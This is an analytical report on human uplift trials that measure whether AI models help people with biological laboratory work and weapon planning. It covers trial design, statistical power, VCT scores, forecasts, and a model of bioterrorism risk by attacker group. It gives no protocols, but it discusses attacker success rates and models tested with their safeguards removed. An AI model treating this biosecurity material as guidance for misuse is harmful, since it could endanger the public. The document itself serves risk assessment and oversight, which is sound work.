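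Poor use of the models was common in both studies, so it can't explain the whole gap either. Zhang and colleagues' participants got much less from the models than they could have, but their accuracy still more than tripled.

The laboratory tasks may have been too difficult, which would explain why the main endpoint was so uninformative and why few people finished the cloning or virus production. Difficulty doesn't explain the modest effect on cell culture, where enough people succeeded that a large improvement in the odds of success would have been detectable. People with models seemed to get further into the tasks, so more time might have helped, but the trial can't show whether they would have finished.

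The remaining explanation is that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to novices. Hong and colleagues chose models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark, but novices who used these models did no better at cloning than those who didn't. In a benchmark question, an expert has usually described the problem clearly and in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory may know only that something has gone wrong, and has to notice the important details, describe them to the model and judge whether its answer makes sense.

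The computer tasks avoided much of this difficulty. Participants could copy a question into a chatbot, and about 80% asked a model directly for an answer at some point. Someone who knew no biology could score well by submitting the model's answers. In a laboratory, the model can only give advice, and one wrong detail may waste days of work without any sign of where the mistake was. Zhang and colleagues' finding that more deference was associated with better results may therefore not hold there. Their participants were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain of an answer they had reached with a model.

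This seems the best explanation for the gap between the two studies, and tacit knowledge seems to matter less than people often assume. But the evidence is indirect, because neither team gave the same people both written and practical versions of the same task. A study that did so could show whether people who write good plans also get good results. Comparing novices who have a model with novices who have an experienced human adviser would also help show how much of the difficulty advice could remove.

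If novices struggle mainly because they can't ask precise questions or recognise wrong answers, a model might help trained biologists more. Hong and colleagues raise this possibility. It fits OpenAI's early study, in which experts seemed to gain more than students, though the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. But experts might instead already know most of what a model could tell them, and so gain less. The trial included only novices, so it can't show which is true. Active Site mentions PhD students as a group future trials could test.

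The laboratory results also depend on the person with the model doing the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The author thinks most of the practical barriers would then disappear. Skilled lab work would solve some of the problems that novices had, but it would not correct a flawed design unless someone noticed the flaw. The cloning results suggest that, with mid-2025 models, novices would often have submitted the wrong design.

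## How quickly does a result go out of date?

The models in an uplift study are often five to ten months old by publication, and readers cite the result for years afterward. A finding of little uplift can go out of date as soon as a better model comes out, while a finding of large uplift lasts longer because later models are usually at least as capable. RAND, OpenAI, Amazon and Active Site all reported little or no measurable uplift in biology, so their results could go out of date quickly.

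### The delay in three studies

RAND tested chatbots from the summer of 2023 and published its report in January 2024, five to seven months later. The result was still in use in July 2026, when Gupta and colleagues called RAND's exercise the work most directly comparable to their own. They noted that RAND had tested models from summer 2023, but they also described the exercise as a test of GPT-4, although RAND never named its models. Readers who don't know which model a study tested can't tell how out of date its result is.

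Whether a result is out of date depends less on the age of the model tested than on whether a better one has replaced it. OpenAI's January 2024 study of experts and students tested GPT-4, which was about ten months old but still the company's most powerful model. The result therefore described OpenAI's best model until the company released GPT-4o less than four months later.

Hong and colleagues ran Active Site's laboratory trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after it began. Participants in the model group got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they could use GPT-5 in at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 in at most five. The trial therefore mainly measured the models of spring 2025.

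Tools and users change too. Hong and colleagues point to Biomni Lab, a newer AI system built for biology. They say it makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, a weak point of the models in their cloning task. They also expect novices to become better at getting help from models. They therefore caution that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4, which Active Site's participants had used, were not capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It said its newer models could handle far more complex scientific tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

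### The pace of biology benchmarks

Anyone with access can put the same benchmark questions to each new model, so benchmarks should show how much models have improved since a study. Developers often use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that the VCT's 322 questions describe laboratory problems, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Virology experts average 22.1% on the test, and o3 outscored 94% of them.

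According to Anthropic, Claude's score on this test rose from below the experts' to comfortably above it within a year, between 2024 and 2025. The models in RAND's and OpenAI's studies predate that change and would probably have scored below the experts. Later Claude models have scored more than twice as high as the experts. The table lists these later models in order of release, from late 2025 to September 2026.

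| Model | VCT score | Score on the updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

The best score rose by nine points with Mythos Preview and has hardly changed since. Small differences in this table mean little, because with 322 questions, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Comparisons between models on the same questions are somewhat more precise. Scores also depend on how the developer runs the test. When Anthropic updated its version to support newer models' settings, Opus 5's score fell by four points and Mythos 5's rose by three, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these changes meaningful.

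Models may have kept improving at biology despite their flat VCT scores. Mythos 5 scored one point lower than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found significant gains across its chemical and biological tests as a whole. Mythos 5 also set a new high on the company's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The scores may be flat because the VCT has become less able to distinguish between the best models.

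Another of Anthropic's tests has a similar problem. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed such drops to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points, and did not think the model had become less capable. Anthropic also plans to stop using a third test because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work biologically.

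By this measure, the two studies from 2024 are badly out of date, and Active Site's trial is less so. But the VCT is a poor guide to what a repeat of that trial would find. Its participants already had models that outscored virologists on the VCT, and most still failed. A model that scored ten points higher might make little difference to them, while one that stopped giving wrong DNA sequences might help a lot.

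### Has Anthropic measured a trend?

Repeating the same human trial on every new model would give better evidence. Anthropic comes closest to this. It tested Claude 3 with about 30 experts in 2024 and has run human studies for many of its later models, but it has changed the task, the participants and the comparison.

| Model | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) | 8–10 contractors per group | Plan for acquiring a weapon | Internet only | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group's score |
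| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Biologists with doctorates | Written virology protocol | Internet only | 1.97 times the control group's score |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with doctorates | Written virology protocol | Internet only | 0.64 against 0.37, or 1.7 times |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Five teams of three | Catastrophic scenario | No control group described | Teams reported moderate to high uplift |
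| Opus 5 (July 2026) | None | Automated tests only | – | – |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Small panels | Catastrophic scenario | No control group described | Biology experts' median uplift rating was 2 out of 4 |

The ratios fall from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.7, probably because Anthropic was measuring different things, not because newer models helped less. The first trial tested contractors on a plan, and the later ones tested trained biologists on a protocol. Even the two virology trials can't be compared by their ratios alone, because a ratio also depends on how well the control group does. For instance, if the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial had scored 0.30, a ratio of 1.97 would mean a score of 0.59 with the model, which is lower than the 0.64 for Mythos Preview despite the higher ratio.

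Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 offers a fairer comparison because the same exercise included both models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Participants came from two companies that supply contractors and had up to two days to write a plan. The model groups used Claude without its safeguards, while the control group had only basic internet resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

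With nine people per group, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. The ratios are also imprecise. If individual scores typically varied by about half of their group's average, the 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 4.0 for Opus 4's ratio and from about 1.1 to 2.7 for Sonnet 4's. Opus 4 users scored about 1.5 times as high as Sonnet 4 users, but the interval for that comparison would run from about 0.9 to 2.4. Under this assumption, the trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped, but it can't establish that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4.

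The virology trials come closest to a series. Anthropic ran one for Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, another for Opus 4.6. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the later system card for Mythos Preview, participants' protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could easily be chance in groups of this size. The drop with Mythos Preview is larger and fits with its higher VCT score, but one improvement isn't enough to establish a trend. No participant produced a complete protocol with any of the three models.

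### From control groups to expert panels

Anthropic's more recent studies mostly use expert opinion instead of control groups. For Mythos 5, each of the five teams had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though every plan had critical gaps. RAND's earlier exercise gave reason to doubt such reports.

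Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5 compared seven chemists who had the model with a control group of three who had only the internet. Anthropic described the uplift as significant. A trial this small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.7 standard deviations or more, so the same trial could easily miss a smaller change between this model and the next.

Anthropic also ran almost the same planning exercise for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the closest thing to a repeated measurement in 2026. Biologists worked in pairs with experts in language models to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and others were general microbiologists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called this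 the strongest evidence from any single test that the model was approaching the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

Three months later, with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher on average than the three generalist teams. Mythos 5.1 was probably no worse than Mythos 5 at helping generalists. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two of six places 20% of the time by chance, and specialist teams would do so another 20% of the time. An exercise with five or six teams is too small to track changes from one model to the next. There was also no control group. Graders estimated that the teams' plans for Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI instead of 16 hours, but nobody tested that estimate.

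Expert ratings vary widely too. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero, the lowest possible score. Their disagreement is larger than any plausible difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, that the model probably remained below the threshold for novel weapons. But it cautioned that this finding might rest on fewer than ten experts, and recommended that Anthropic recruit more.

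Anthropic's policy allows it to skip human uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. It skipped them for Opus 5, which it considered weaker overall than Mythos 5. This reasoning is sound if the new model really is weaker, since the stronger model's result then serves as an upper limit. But Opus 5 matched or slightly outscored Mythos 5 on many of the automated tests. Anthropic judged it weaker mainly because of how it worked on longer tasks, including a habit of checking its own work unproductively. A human trial could have tested that judgment, but Anthropic relied on it when deciding not to run one.

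Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, likewise reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. When each model differs only slightly from the one before, it is easy to justify reusing the last result, but the differences can add up over several models.

It can be hard to tell how out of date even a developer's own trial is. People who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly. Testing before release gives results sooner, but leaves some uncertainty about whether they apply to the released model.

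### Trials by other developers

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven companies listed a human uplift trial in biology for Anthropic but none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before, so the comparison presumably covered only models current in 2025.

OpenAI repeated its early design once, for GPT-4o, so it has only two related studies. Amazon's trial is much larger than any of Anthropic's, but its retest measured whether new safeguards worked, not whether a more capable model gave more uplift. Gupta and colleagues also expect their scoring rubrics and thresholds to need recalibrating as models improve. If Amazon changes them, it will have the same difficulty as Anthropic in comparing results from year to year.

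### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author on Active Site's trial, argues that rigorous trials can't fit into commercial release schedules. A trial can take many weeks, while a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year and more over time. Developers would still run benchmarks on every release, and the trials would check whether those benchmarks predicted what people could do.

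Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. Four people had to work on Active Site's trial for more than a year, though he expects later trials to be quicker to set up. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but Righetti points out that models now surpass experts on most benchmarks within months, which shortens the benchmarks' useful life.

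Two trials a year would still leave long gaps. If each trial took as long as Active Site's to run and publish, its result would be about eight months old when published, counting from the start of the trial, and 14 months old just before the next result replaced it. Publishing two months after the last session, instead of six, would reduce those ages to four and ten months. Anthropic alone introduced at least eight models between February and September 2026, so several new models would still appear between trials.

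Righetti accepts such gaps when a developer can reverse its decision. If a trial finds a closed model more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this argument fails if a release can't be undone, the stakes are too high, or the wait for the next trial is too long.

The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, so a trial could prevent harm only if it came before the release. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model later, but this doesn't take back what users have already learned. Someone who has obtained a working plan, for example, no longer needs the model for that part of the task.

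The number of participants required is another difficulty. Active Site's trial would have needed about 540 to reach its planned power. Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed and that it's easy to let participants use another model. That is true if everyone in the model group can choose among several models, as in Active Site's trial, but such a trial measures only the effect of having all of them. To learn what each model contributes, researchers would need a separate group for each, so every added model would require more participants.

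The outside critique of Anthropic's assessment puts more weight on automated tests. It warns that evaluations requiring a lot of expert time may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster, and recommends that developers build new automated tests for the hardest steps in making a weapon. Righetti would presumably reply that automated tests alone can no longer rule out serious risk. The two proposals are compatible, since trials would still be needed to show whether high scores on the new tests translate into human performance. More expert panels would not meet that need unless they included people working without the model.

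Righetti also wants developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary, because building reliable ones can take months. A developer that already had tested safeguards could tighten them soon after a worrying result, so it would matter less if the result came late.

His proposal seems worthwhile for checking benchmarks, but a developer can't rely on two trials a year to determine whether its newest model is safe to release. The trials would be most useful if researchers kept the tasks, scoring and participant requirements the same each time, which Anthropic has not done. The control group's results would then stay useful for longer, because novices' performance with the internet alone should change more slowly than their performance with the latest model, provided that researchers keep AI out of the search results. A later team could combine Active Site's control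 group with a smaller new one and put more of its participants in the model group. It would still need the new control group to check whether changes in recruitment, laboratory conditions or staff experience had shifted the baseline.

Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and record how they perform as new models come out. This would shorten the wait for a result, but each model might be the newest for only a few weeks, so an eight-week laboratory course would again span several releases. Shorter tasks would fit better but would leave out much of the slow work that Active Site's participants found hardest.

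## Can a result on one model predict the effect of a more capable one?

A more capable model will probably help people at least as much as the model a study tested, so positive results tend to hold for later models, while null results don't. Marcus made this argument about OpenAI's first study, writing that even if GPT-4 couldn't give any malicious expert enough help to build something dangerous, nobody could conclude that GPT-5 wouldn't.

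### What carries forward

The uplift measured with one model is a minimum for a more capable model if three premises are true. The tested model must really have improved people's performance. The more capable model must help the same people with the same task at least as much. People must also be able to use the new model as freely as participants used the old one.

After a null result, the same premises imply only that a more capable model would provide at least about zero uplift, which doesn't rule out a large effect. A null result can still support conclusions about weaker models if the study sets an upper limit on uplift. If a study shows that a model raises scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations, weaker models should also stay below 0.2. Anthropic used this reasoning when it skipped human trials for Opus 5, which it considered weaker than Mythos 5. But researchers need about 310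 people per group to reliably exclude an uplift of 0.2, so a null result from a small study rarely provides a useful limit, even for weaker models.

Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, so it is safer to assume that later models will also have an effect than that the effect will be at least as large. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, the group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, but the low end of the plausible range, about 1.6 times, is a safer minimum for later models.

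*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. With 25 people per group, a two-sided test at that threshold has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.0 standard deviations. Such a strict threshold would be a poor choice for an early-warning test, but it seems reasonable for a claim that people will apply to several later models. The guidelines also advise treating a single study as evidence about one particular model, task and group of users. Applying its result to a more capable model therefore requires separate evidence that better models help at least as much.

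Null results still have some value. Luca Righetti of METR says that Active Site's trial helped establish how often novices succeed without a model, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds an uplift of 15 percentage points, people will be better able to interpret it.

Último Segundo describes two Anthropic trials that had different results but tested different tasks as well as different models. In 2024, people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet, and Anthropic found no evidence that Claude helped. Its 2025 trial tested planning instead and did find uplift. Models may already have helped more with written plans than with procedures in 2024, so the two trials don't show how much of the change came from the better model.

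### When a better model might not help more

A newer model may refuse requests that an older one answered. Researchers often remove safeguards before a study, so a positive result describes what the model can do rather than what the public can get from it. The result may also lead the developer to restrict the model, as happened with Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's model. If the tested model refused many requests, a null result can stop applying to that same model once someone finds a way around its safeguards. Predicting one model's effect from another's is therefore safest when neither has safeguards. A claim about what people can do with a released model needs separate evidence about how well its safeguards work.

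Changes in users will probably support the premise. Righetti points out that a trial measures a model's capability combined with participants' ability to use it. He thinks participants may learn slowly and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. But there is little evidence that experience helps. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' earlier experience with language models and how much the models helped them with cell culture (p = 0.12). Participants with access to models also rated them less helpful in week eight than in week two.

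People often do worse with a model than the model does alone, as Zhang and colleagues found on several biology tests. If users are limiting the results, a more capable model may not help them more.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this by having over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers work either without a model or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, the models' own answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The best models averaged more than 6 alone, while people without a model averaged 3.5. People with a model averaged about 4.3, regardless of which model they had. They improved on the answers of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but made the answers of the strongest models worse.

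Strong and weak models improved the quality of people's work by about the same amount. This is compatible with the premise, which only requires a better model to help at least as much as a weaker one. A positive result with the weak models would therefore also have held for the strong ones.

The flat trend is also less conclusive than it looks. Its p-value of 0.85 doesn't show how steep an increase the data could exclude. Participants earned a bonus for any grade of 5 or above, so they had little reason to turn a 5 into a 6. They may have used better models to save time instead, since tasks took about 8% less time for each year of model progress. (Merali gave the control group a release date of month zero. If the analysis of time included that group, part of this trend comes from having any model, not from having a newer one.)

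*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, did find that quality rose with better models. 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in computing power raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, and the gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. So whether users limit the benefit seems to depend on the task. Novices in biology also have a lot to gain, but they may be worse than less skilled translators at judging whether an answer is right.

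The gap between how well a model performs alone and how well a person performs using it could also close without a new model. On the molecular biology test used by Zhang and colleagues, novices would have nearly doubled their score by submitting the best model's answers.

### Steady growth, a plateau or a sudden rise

Even if better models always help at least as much as weaker ones, uplift could follow several patterns. It might grow steadily with each generation. It might level off because of a bottleneck that no model can affect, such as access to equipment. Or it might stay near zero for several generations and then rise quickly.

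A project with several steps can produce the last two patterns. Active Site explains that the chance of completing a series of tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. The table applies this to an invented project with five steps. The last column adds a sixth step at which only 10% of people succeed, whichever model they use.

| Success at each of five steps | Complete all five | Complete all six |
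|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 33% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 77% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Raising success at each step from 50% to 60% adds only 5 percentage points to the overall success rate, while raising it from 60% to 80% adds 25. Gradual improvement in a model's advice could therefore cause a sudden rise in completed projects. The sixth step limits overall success to 10%, however good the model becomes. This limit doesn't show up in ratios, because moving from 50% to 80% per step multiplies overall success about tenfold in both columns.

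Suppose people without a model have a 50% chance of completing each step of a five-step project, and two successive models raise it to 60% and then 80%. Researchers test each model with 25 people per group and count completed projects. Using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, they have about a 2% chance of finding a significant effect for the first model and about an 85% chance for the second. They would probably report no effect for the first model and a large effect for the second, even though both helped at every step. With the sixth step added, they would almost certainly find no significant effect for either.

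A study of one model can't show which of these patterns holds because it provides only one point on the curve. Even if researchers knew that exactly 5% of people succeed with today's model, the figure for the next model could be 5%, 6% or 30%. Recruiting more participants would only make the estimate for today's model more precise.

Comparing two models is also difficult if progress is gradual. If uplift in biology grew at the rate Merali measured among translators, researchers would need about 485 people per group to detect the effect of a tenfold increase in computing power.

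Results for individual steps are more informative. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, molecular cloning was difficult partly because the models gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 model that recommends the right DNA fragments and assembly method.

Suppose better advice had allowed everyone to complete the cloning task. At most 18% of the model group could then have completed all three core tasks, because only 18% produced the virus. That would be more than three times the actual rate of 5%, but virus production would have become the new bottleneck. (The limit could be higher if people spent the time they saved on virus production.)

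The trial also shows that multiplying success rates can be misleading. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about 2% of the control group and 3% of the model group would have completed the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, probably because the more able participants succeeded at several tasks. When people's abilities vary this much, overall success should rise more gradually than in the table, because the most able people succeed while average success rates are still low.

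Researchers disagree about whether practical skill is a lasting bottleneck. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lab inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this, as more than half of the control group learned cell culture without a teacher. But few participants completed all the core tasks, so learning one basic skill in eight weeks is much easier than mastering several.

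Better interfaces could also quite suddenly remove limits that seemed fixed with text chatbots. The Los Alamos team, in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, expects video and voice to be essential to the kind of AI lab assistant that would most help low-skilled users, but its own video set-up worked poorly.

### Can benchmarks predict uplift?

Developers can run benchmarks on every new model, so a reliable way to predict human uplift from the scores would make many trials unnecessary. To develop one, researchers would need to measure uplift for several models with very different scores, using the same task and similar participants. The relationship between scores and uplift would also have to hold for models that score higher than any of those tested.

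Very few data exist to answer this question. Researchers have published roughly a dozen controlled comparisons in biology, but they used different tasks, participants and scoring methods. RAND didn't name its models, so nobody can look up their benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues let participants choose among several models, so each study measured their combined effect. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through and found no significant effect on their results, but only 11% of participants used it. Laboratory data are scarcer still. The earlier hands-on studies that Hong and colleagues could cite had ten or fewer participants, covered short periods, or both.

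Anthropic's virology trials come closest to what is needed. The three models tested, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scored 48%, 48% and 57% on the VCT. With only two different scores, researchers could fit a straight line to the results but couldn't check whether the relationship was linear. VCT scores also can't account for the difference in critical failures between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which scored the same.

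Suppose researchers tested three models with these VCT scores on 25 people each, and people's performance rose linearly with the score. Their prediction for a model that scored 70% would still have a margin of error of about 1.0 standard deviations either way. If they divided the same 75 people among six models with scores spread evenly from 10% to 60%, the margin would fall to about 0.5. Including old, weak models can therefore make the prediction more precise, even though few attackers would choose them.

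How people use a model is another source of error in these predictions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model alone scored more than twice as high on the molecular biology test as on Humanity's Last Exam, but novices using models scored slightly lower on the molecular biology test than on the exam. Some novices had found exam questions online, which may explain part of this discrepancy. But in Merali's study too, the models' own grades rose steeply while the grades of people using them did not.

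Using more benchmarks may not help much. Righetti notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated, even across different domains. If so, another score would add little information about what users can do with a model.

It might work better to test models on the questions that novices ask. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the advice in transcripts from the laboratory trial. Researchers could put participants' questions from such transcripts to each new model and have experts grade the answers. This would include the vague and badly framed questions that most benchmarks leave out, but it would miss part of the interaction, because a different answer would have led the participant to ask something else.

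### What did forecasters expect?

Another way to predict uplift is to ask experts and skilled forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of Active Site's trial came out, made up of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

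| | Control group | Model group | Model group ÷ control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Forecasters overestimated success in both groups, but by much more in the model group. Part of the error came from underestimating how difficult the tasks were. If forecasters had predicted the control group's success rate correctly and kept the same ratio between the groups, they would have predicted about 15% for the model group, still nearly three times the actual rate.

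The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with a model. It is less certain that they were wrong about the ratio, because the trial's 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and includes 2.3. Virologists made the worst forecasts of the success rates, but the ratio between their two medians was the closest to the actual result. (Dividing one median by another only approximates the ratio that a typical forecaster expected.)

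This does not show that superforecasters are better than virologists at predicting uplift. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and none of the differences they tested between the groups was statistically significant. All 77 people forecast the same trial, so one shared misunderstanding could have affected all their forecasts.

Forecasters overestimated how well people would do with models in this trial, but according to Parry and colleagues, most have underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks in the near term. Both errors could occur if forecasters assume that novices mainly lack knowledge. They may underestimate how quickly models acquire it while overestimating how much it helps.

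The overestimate may also have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. In their own trial, control participants also became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They expected 7% of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range reflects agreement among forecasters and doesn't measure how certain the outcome is. With four successes among 77 people, even the true rate for the 2025 models could have been from about 1% to 13%.

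The revised forecasts imply slow, steady growth. They could be far too low if improved advice removes an important bottleneck. A repeat trial of the same size might not show whether they were right, either. If 11% succeeded with models in 2030 and the control group's rate stayed at 6.6%, researchers would need about 650 people per group to reliably detect the difference. (The section *What does a measured uplift say about biological risk?* covers these forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk.)

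### A trial designed for prediction

Researchers could study how uplift changes as models improve by testing several generations of models in one trial. They would randomly assign people to a control group or to one of four models released over several years. Everyone would do the same tasks during the same period, and graders would score everyone's work the same way. Differences between the groups could then come from the models or from chance, but not from changes in the task or the type of participant.

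Merali's experiments show that this is feasible for short office tasks. It would be harder in a laboratory, where each participant needs equipment and several weeks. Researchers would also have to keep the exact version of each model fixed throughout, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. Developers would therefore need to keep old models available. Open-weight models would avoid that problem because researchers can store their own copies.

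A trial like this needs fewer people than a series of separate comparisons. If each model generation improves scores by another 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people per group to distinguish one generation from the next, but about 40 per group to detect the trend across all four.

Finding the shape of the curve takes more participants. Researchers would need about 90 people per group to distinguish steady growth from a gain of 0.6 standard deviations that came entirely with the last generation, or entirely with the second. (All these figures are for two-sided tests at the 5% level with 80% power.) With a control group, that makes 450 people, fewer than in Amazon's study but nearly three times as many as in Active Site's. The calculation assumes graded scores, and counting only completed projects would usually require many more participants.

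Before the trial, researchers would register predictions based on benchmark scores, expected success at individual steps, and forecasters' judgments. Righetti found registered predictions a very useful reference point when interpreting Active Site's result. Researchers could make the test stricter by publishing the results for the three older models first, then having everyone predict the result for the newest. The simplest prediction is that the newest model will help as much as the one before it. If a formula based on benchmark scores were repeatedly more accurate than that, developers would have good reason to use it between trials.

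A formula that worked for four generations of models could still fail for the fifth, especially if the new model came with better tools or a new way to guide users through physical work. The trial would also measure people's skill with models during one period, and that skill could change with years of practice. Its results would apply to one set of tasks and one type of user. Righetti expects trials of expert teams working on new weapon designs to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Such experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define for research that nobody has done before.

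## What does a measured uplift say about biological risk?

A measured uplift supplies one part of a risk estimate that needs several. To estimate the expected harm from biological attacks, analysts can divide potential attackers into groups, multiply four numbers for each group and add up the results:

expected harm per year = sum over all groups of (number of people × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does)

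An uplift study helps estimate an attacker's chance of success. To succeed, an attacker has to plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, escape detection and cause an outbreak, but most studies test only one of these stages. The studies also don't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm would follow.

### One uplift, two groups

In the invented example below, one person in a million in each group attempts an attack each year, and every successful attack does the same harm.

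| | Trained biologists | People without laboratory training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 10 |
| Success in the laboratory | 20% | 0.1% |
| Success at all other stages | 20% | 5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| The same, if a model adds 10 percentage points in the laboratory | 0.006 | 0.0505 |
| The same, if a model doubles success in the laboratory | 0.008 | 0.001 |

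If the model raises laboratory success by 10 percentage points, it adds one successful attack every 500 years among the biologists and one every 20 years among the untrained. If it doubles laboratory success instead, it adds eight times as many successful attacks among the biologists as among the untrained. Readers therefore can't tell how dangerous a model is from a report that it "doubled success" or "added 10 points" unless they also know whom it helped and how often those people succeeded before.

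The added risk depends just as much on the other stages. If untrained people had a 0.1% chance of completing them instead of 5%, the 10-point gain would add only one attack every 1,000 years.

### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a calculation of this kind for individuals and groups of up to five people who might start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He drew on case studies, interviews and forecasts. He then imagined an AI that, in a randomised trial, would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a particular virus from 1% to 11%. The AI would also help them write attack plans that security experts rated satisfactory.

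The table shows his central estimates without and with such AI. The last row combines these with his figures for evading detection to give each group's share of the risk.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
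| Share of total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any new safeguards. (Righetti labels one set of figures as the share of attackers who would be caught. His totals only work if it is the share who would not, so the last row uses it that way.)

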